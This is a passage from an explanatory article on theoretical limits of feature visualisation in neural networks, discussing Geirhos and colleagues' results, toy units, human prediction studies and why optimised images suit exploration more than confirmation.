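Some of these assumptions still help. If a unit is convex, the theorem rules out only guarantees that a prediction is within less than a quarter of the range, instead of half. A limit on how fast the activation changes can help more. If the activation can rise by at most 1.2 times the change in brightness, a unit that goes from 0 at black to 1 at white must be between 0.4 and 0.6 at mid-grey, and one can predict its activation within 0.1 at every brightness. If the limit is 2, the activation at mid-grey could be anything from 0 to 1.

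More surprisingly, linear units with several inputs can share a preferred image but respond very differently to other images. Suppose two units each take as input a left pixel l and a right pixel r, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One computes 0.99l + 0.01(1 − r) and the other 0.01l + 0.99(1 − r). Both respond most to white on the left and black on the right, and least to the reverse. But for two white pixels, the first gives 0.99 and the second 0.01. The preferred image doesn't show that the first unit almost ignores the right pixel and the second almost ignores the left.

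Fixing the image's norm ‖x‖, as Erhan and colleagues did, would reveal this, because the preferred image is then proportional to the unit's weights and has nearly all its contrast in the pixel that matters. Geirhos and colleagues likewise note that regularisation could make linear units predictable. A regulariser can therefore make a picture more informative, although it is usually a reason to trust the picture less.

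### How far the theorems reach

The theorems are about worst cases. They prove that a misleading function exists, but not that training often produces one. This is true even of the result for trained networks, because Geirhos and colleagues count a network as trained if there is some set of data that it fits best. Their proof can therefore choose data to suit the function, and doesn't show that training on ImageNet would produce such a unit. They describe how likely this is as an open question, but argue that their examples are simple enough for ordinary training to learn.

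People do better than chance at predicting activations from optimised images. This is consistent with the theorems, which rule out a guarantee that such predictions are right but allow them to be usually right. Geirhos and colleagues argue that a person's assumptions can happen to suit one unit but would fail for another with the same extremes. This is correct, but people succeeded with units drawn at random from several networks, so their assumptions evidently suit many real units.

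Those experiments also mostly tested photographs near the two extremes, where A and B agree. With optimised images, people's accuracy fell close to chance for photographs at the 99th percentile of activation. One would expect such a failure if the pictures reveal the extremes but little about the activations in between.

The theorems suggest that simpler units should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of GoogLeNet, using people's results from the comparison of nine networks. For each unit, they started searches from 20 strongly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction from step to step. People did better on units whose gradient changed direction less at the start of the search (the rank correlation was −0.36). But people's results did not correlate with a second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight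 line. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

A set of varied images, such as those from a search with a diversity term, gives more information than one maximum and one minimum. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their theorems extend to such sets, since two functions can share five or ten maxima and still differ greatly, even near those maxima. The images still rule out some possibilities. For example, if mid-grey gives an activation of 0.98, the unit can't be A.

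One can infer more from the set by knowing something else about the unit, such as a limit on how fast its activation changes. Suppose the activation can't change by more than twice the change in brightness. If it is 0.98 for mid-grey (brightness 0.5) and 1 for white (brightness 1), it could still fall to 0.49 somewhere between them. Adding a third image with brightness 0.75 and activation 0.99 raises the lowest possible value to 0.735. With enough images, one could be fairly sure that the unit tolerates the whole range.

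A small set of images works well for a complex cell if its images vary only in phase, because a dozen cover the full cycle closely. But the images for a unit like the chickadee output probably vary in at least ten ways, so six or nine images leave most combinations untested.

The same reasoning applies to dataset examples and to tests with chosen transformations, because they also cover a finite number of images. Any conclusion about untested images depends on assumptions about how the unit behaves between the tested ones, so the theorems are not a reason to prefer photographs to optimised images.

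### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network, but not to confirm a claim about it. They advise researchers to combine the images with dataset examples and other methods, and to run the check on any new visualisation method. They also suggest designing networks with more structure, such as units that are closer to linear, to make stronger guarantees possible.

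Someone who controls a network can alter it so that its pictures no longer match its behaviour on photographs. An auditor inspecting a network that someone else built therefore shouldn't rely on the pictures, even if they would have been informative for the original network.

Distinguishing exploring from confirming is especially useful for claims about invariance. A misleading picture does little harm if it only suggests an experiment, because the experiment can show that the picture was misleading. In the one-pixel example, a single measurement at mid-grey distinguishes A from B, whereas a better search for the most exciting image would return white for both.
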